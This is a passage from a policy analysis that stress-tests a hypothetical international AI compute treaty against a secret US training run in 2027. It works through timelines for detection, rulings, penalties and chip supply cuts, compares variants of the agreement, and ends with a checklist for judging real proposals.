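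The least certain figure in the test is the 60 days to detection. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling. At that rate, the whole run would draw nearly a gigawatt. Satellites can easily find data centres of that size, but Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it or how much. Evidence of the breach would probably have to come from an employee or an intelligence service, and 60 days seems optimistic for that.

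A ruling takes another 30 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused member about a week to answer. The test allows three more weeks for the partners to request an inspection, for the United States to refuse it, and for a vote in which the United States cannot take part. This is much faster than in trade law, where the ruling against the American steel tariffs took about 16 months.

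The partners then need 30 days to agree on a joint penalty. That is longer than the two weeks the European Community took over the Falklands, but much shorter than the ten months the Security Council took over Iran. The penalty combines immediate tariffs with a halt to Korean memory exports and Taiwanese chip fabrication. The memory halt takes eight weeks to reduce deliveries of finished chips, and the fabrication halt takes 16. The test also assumes that American companies have no stockpiles and that no partner gives in to American pressure. Both assumptions favour the coalition.

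| Day | Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The run starts |
| 60 | 30 April | The partners obtain evidence |
| 90 | 30 May | They rule that the United States is in breach |
| 100 | 9 June | The run ends |
| 120 | 29 June | Tariffs and supply cuts start |
| 176 | 24 August | The memory halt reduces chip deliveries |
| 232 | 19 October | The fabrication halt reduces them further |

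The run ends 20 days before the penalty starts and 76 days before chip deliveries fall. Faster detection alone would not fix this. Even if the partners had found the run on its first day, the chip shortage would have started 16 days after the run ended, and it would not have affected chips already installed.

The supply cut would do much more harm to the next run. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the American stock of chips is growing at that rate, a memory halt that stopped all chip deliveries after eight weeks would leave the United States with 54% less compute after a year than it would otherwise have had.

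The penalty might still end the current run by changing the president's mind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already make its companies slow down with almost no preparation, so a president who gave in could presumably stop the run within days. A useful measure of each version of the agreement is therefore the time the United States would spend under penalty before the run ended, which is zero in the starting case.

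### Changing one assumption at a time

**China is a member.** China could start its own training run above the limit as soon as it had evidence, without waiting for a vote. The threat is credible, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China might also hold back equipment. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a prediction that deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers would slow if Beijing thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

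None of this would stop an American run already under way. A Chinese run that started on day 60 might persuade the White House to hurry, and it would destroy the training limit. The prospect of a Chinese response would have to deter the White House before the American run began. Membership would also be difficult, because Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty alongside Taiwan as an equal state. Taiwan would need some other status, as in the World Trade Organization, where it is a "separate customs territory".

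**Inspectors are already on site.** Suppose they have their own power meter at each large data centre. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

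Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, it also increased the compute a model needed to reach the same quality by 93–267%. On the same chips, that would stretch the 100-day run to between 193 and 367 days.

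All the data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. At the daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors watching 100 sites would have about one false alarm every ten days. The test therefore allows a week for them to check the company's records before they accuse anyone. Detection on day 7 instead of day 60 moves the penalty up to day 67, 33 days before the run ends.

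Washington could respond by expelling the inspectors, which would at least be public evidence that something was wrong. AI Frontiers suggests export controls or sabotage as a fallback if a country withdraws access, but export controls would be too slow here.

Inspections at declared sites might also lead the company to train at an undeclared one. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years, even on generous assumptions. That is roughly the longest run worth starting under a strict treaty. The maximum length in years is 1 divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending, which Parshall assumes add up to about 0.49. Two years would give the partners plenty of time to search, and only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask a load of that size. But the partners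 would need American electricity records to find the site, and the government in breach could withhold them.

**Penalties start automatically.** If tariffs and supply cuts begin on the day of the ruling, the United States is under penalty for only the last ten days of the training run. But without a second decision to impose penalties, Washington also has less time to persuade members to drop out.

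**The run needs chips that have not arrived.** Suppose the company has to fill a new gigawatt-scale data centre, which takes 12 months on the fastest current plan, according to Finke. Chips arrive at an even rate, and the company trains on whatever it has, since Epoch AI thinks developers can add more during a run. After t days, it has done as much work as the full site could do in t²/730 days. The run needs as much work as the full site could do in 100 days, so it finishes on day 270.

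If deliveries stop on day 176, the company has 48% of its chips and has done 42% of the work. It can finish the rest on those chips by day 295, so the supply cut delays the model by only 25 days. But the United States is now under penalty for 175 days before the run ends.

**Taiwan or Japan drops out.** Neither departure changes the dates, because cutting off Korean memory takes effect fastest. If Taiwan left, though, factories could keep making some AI chips with Micron's memory, and South Korea would face most of Washington's anger. Losing Japan would matter less in 2027, because most of what Japan could withhold would take longer to have an effect.

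| Change | Penalty starts (day) | Chip deliveries fall (day) | Run ends (day) | Days under penalty before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 176 | 100 | 0 |
| China can answer in kind | 60 for China, 120 for the others | 176 | 100 | 40, from China only |
| Inspectors on site | 67 | 123 | 100 | 33 |
| Automatic penalties | 90 | 146 | 100 | 10 |
| Run needs undelivered chips | 120 | 176 | 295 | 175 |
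| Taiwan drops out | 120 | 176, but not to zero | 100 | 0 |
| Japan drops out | 120 | 176 | 100 | 0 |

Whether the United States needs undelivered chips matters most, mainly because the run takes much longer if it does. The coalition can't easily create that need while the United States has millions of chips installed. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would remove existing chips and dismantle the supply chain. They thought a breach might then take a decade or more, but they were not convinced that this was worth losing the benefits of the chips. The problem may ease somewhat on its own, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, twice as fast as chip sales. If both trends continue, the share of installed chips needed for a frontier run of fixed length will double every year.

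Inspectors matter most among the changes that negotiators could write into a treaty. China's reply comes a week earlier, but it ends the restraint the treaty was meant to protect. Inspectors and automatic penalties also work much better together. With both, the penalty would start on day 37 and deliveries would drop on day 93. If the run also needed undelivered chips, the company would have only a quarter of them by then and would not finish until day 439. That is well beyond nine months, so the company might well give up.

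### If China breaks the limit

Suppose China has joined and breaks the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that China has about 1.1 million frontier chips, though this may miss smuggled and rented ones. A 100-day run would use more than half of them, which would disrupt the whole Chinese AI industry and be hard to hide. A run on 200,000 chips would be easier to hide but would take about 290 days.

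If the partners detected the slower run on day 60, the United States could impose its own penalties immediately and keep them in place for about 230 days before the run ended. Detection could take much longer in China, where employees have less protection and the state controls the electricity records. But even if it took 200 days, the penalties could still be in place for about 90 days before the run ended.

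The weakness is that Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten. It could instead threaten to relax its own limits if China speeds up, as AI Futures Project suggests. Under that proposal, American limits would be based on how much risk the United States could avoid by acting alone. The threat to relax them would be believable because many American companies would be glad to carry it out.

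### If the United States leaves openly

Now suppose that on 1 March the president announces that the United States will leave, giving the four months' notice Finke recommends. That is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements Finke cites for comparison. The partners need no evidence or ruling to act. If they agree on a penalty in 30 days, it starts on 31 March, and chip deliveries start to fall on 26 May. The company can legally start its training run on 1 July and finishes it on 9 October.

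The United States is then under penalty for 192 days before the model is finished, compared with none after a secret breach. But the partners can't stop the run, because the company can use installed chips or build a new cluster during the notice period. xAI built its 100,000-chip Colossus data centre in 122 days, according to an Elon Musk post quoted by Fortune (2024), and 1 March to 1 July is also 122 days.

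On this comparison, a president who has already decided to exceed the limit has a reason to cheat instead of leaving. To change that, the partners would have to make the penalty for a secret breach clearly heavier than the penalty for leaving, and keep it in place long after the training run ended. They could, for example, ban the resulting model and anything built from it for several years. They would also have to state in the treaty that penalties can follow a lawful exit.

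### A checklist for real proposals

Anyone judging a proposal can repeat this test by answering the following questions, with a number of days wherever possible.

1. How quickly could the strongest member finish a forbidden run on chips it already has?
2. How soon would the others have evidence, and has anyone tested the method against an operator who was trying to hide?
3. What happens if the accused member refuses or expels inspectors?
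4. Who rules on a breach, by what deadline, and can the accused block the ruling?
5. Which penalties start without another decision?
6. How long after that does each penalty begin to hurt, and is the run still going?
7. Does the penalty survive if the most important supplier drops out, and who covers that supplier's losses?
8. Does a secret breach cost more than leaving openly?
9. When does the limit tighten as training methods improve?

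If the answers to questions 2, 4, 5 and 6 add up to more than the answer to question 1, the agreement can punish a breach but probably can't interrupt one. It might still deter a government that cares about the later penalties.

One warning sign is a treaty text that describes monitoring in detail but promises only "appropriate measures" in response to violations. Research has a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis ends at detection and does not specify the response. Another warning sign is a limit that takes effect before anyone can check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Until that hardware is installed, a treaty that relied on it would have no working checks.

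Budgets and national laws are better evidence than treaty language that the members are prepared to act against the United States. An inspectorate with no staff cannot meet a seven-day deadline, and an empty compensation fund will not reassure South Korea. Another sign is whether the members have ever rehearsed a breach by the United States, rather than one by China or a small outsider. The clearest sign may be whether South Korea or Taiwan has passed a law that would let it halt chip exports to American customers after a ruling. If neither has, the members have agreed only to discuss a penalty.
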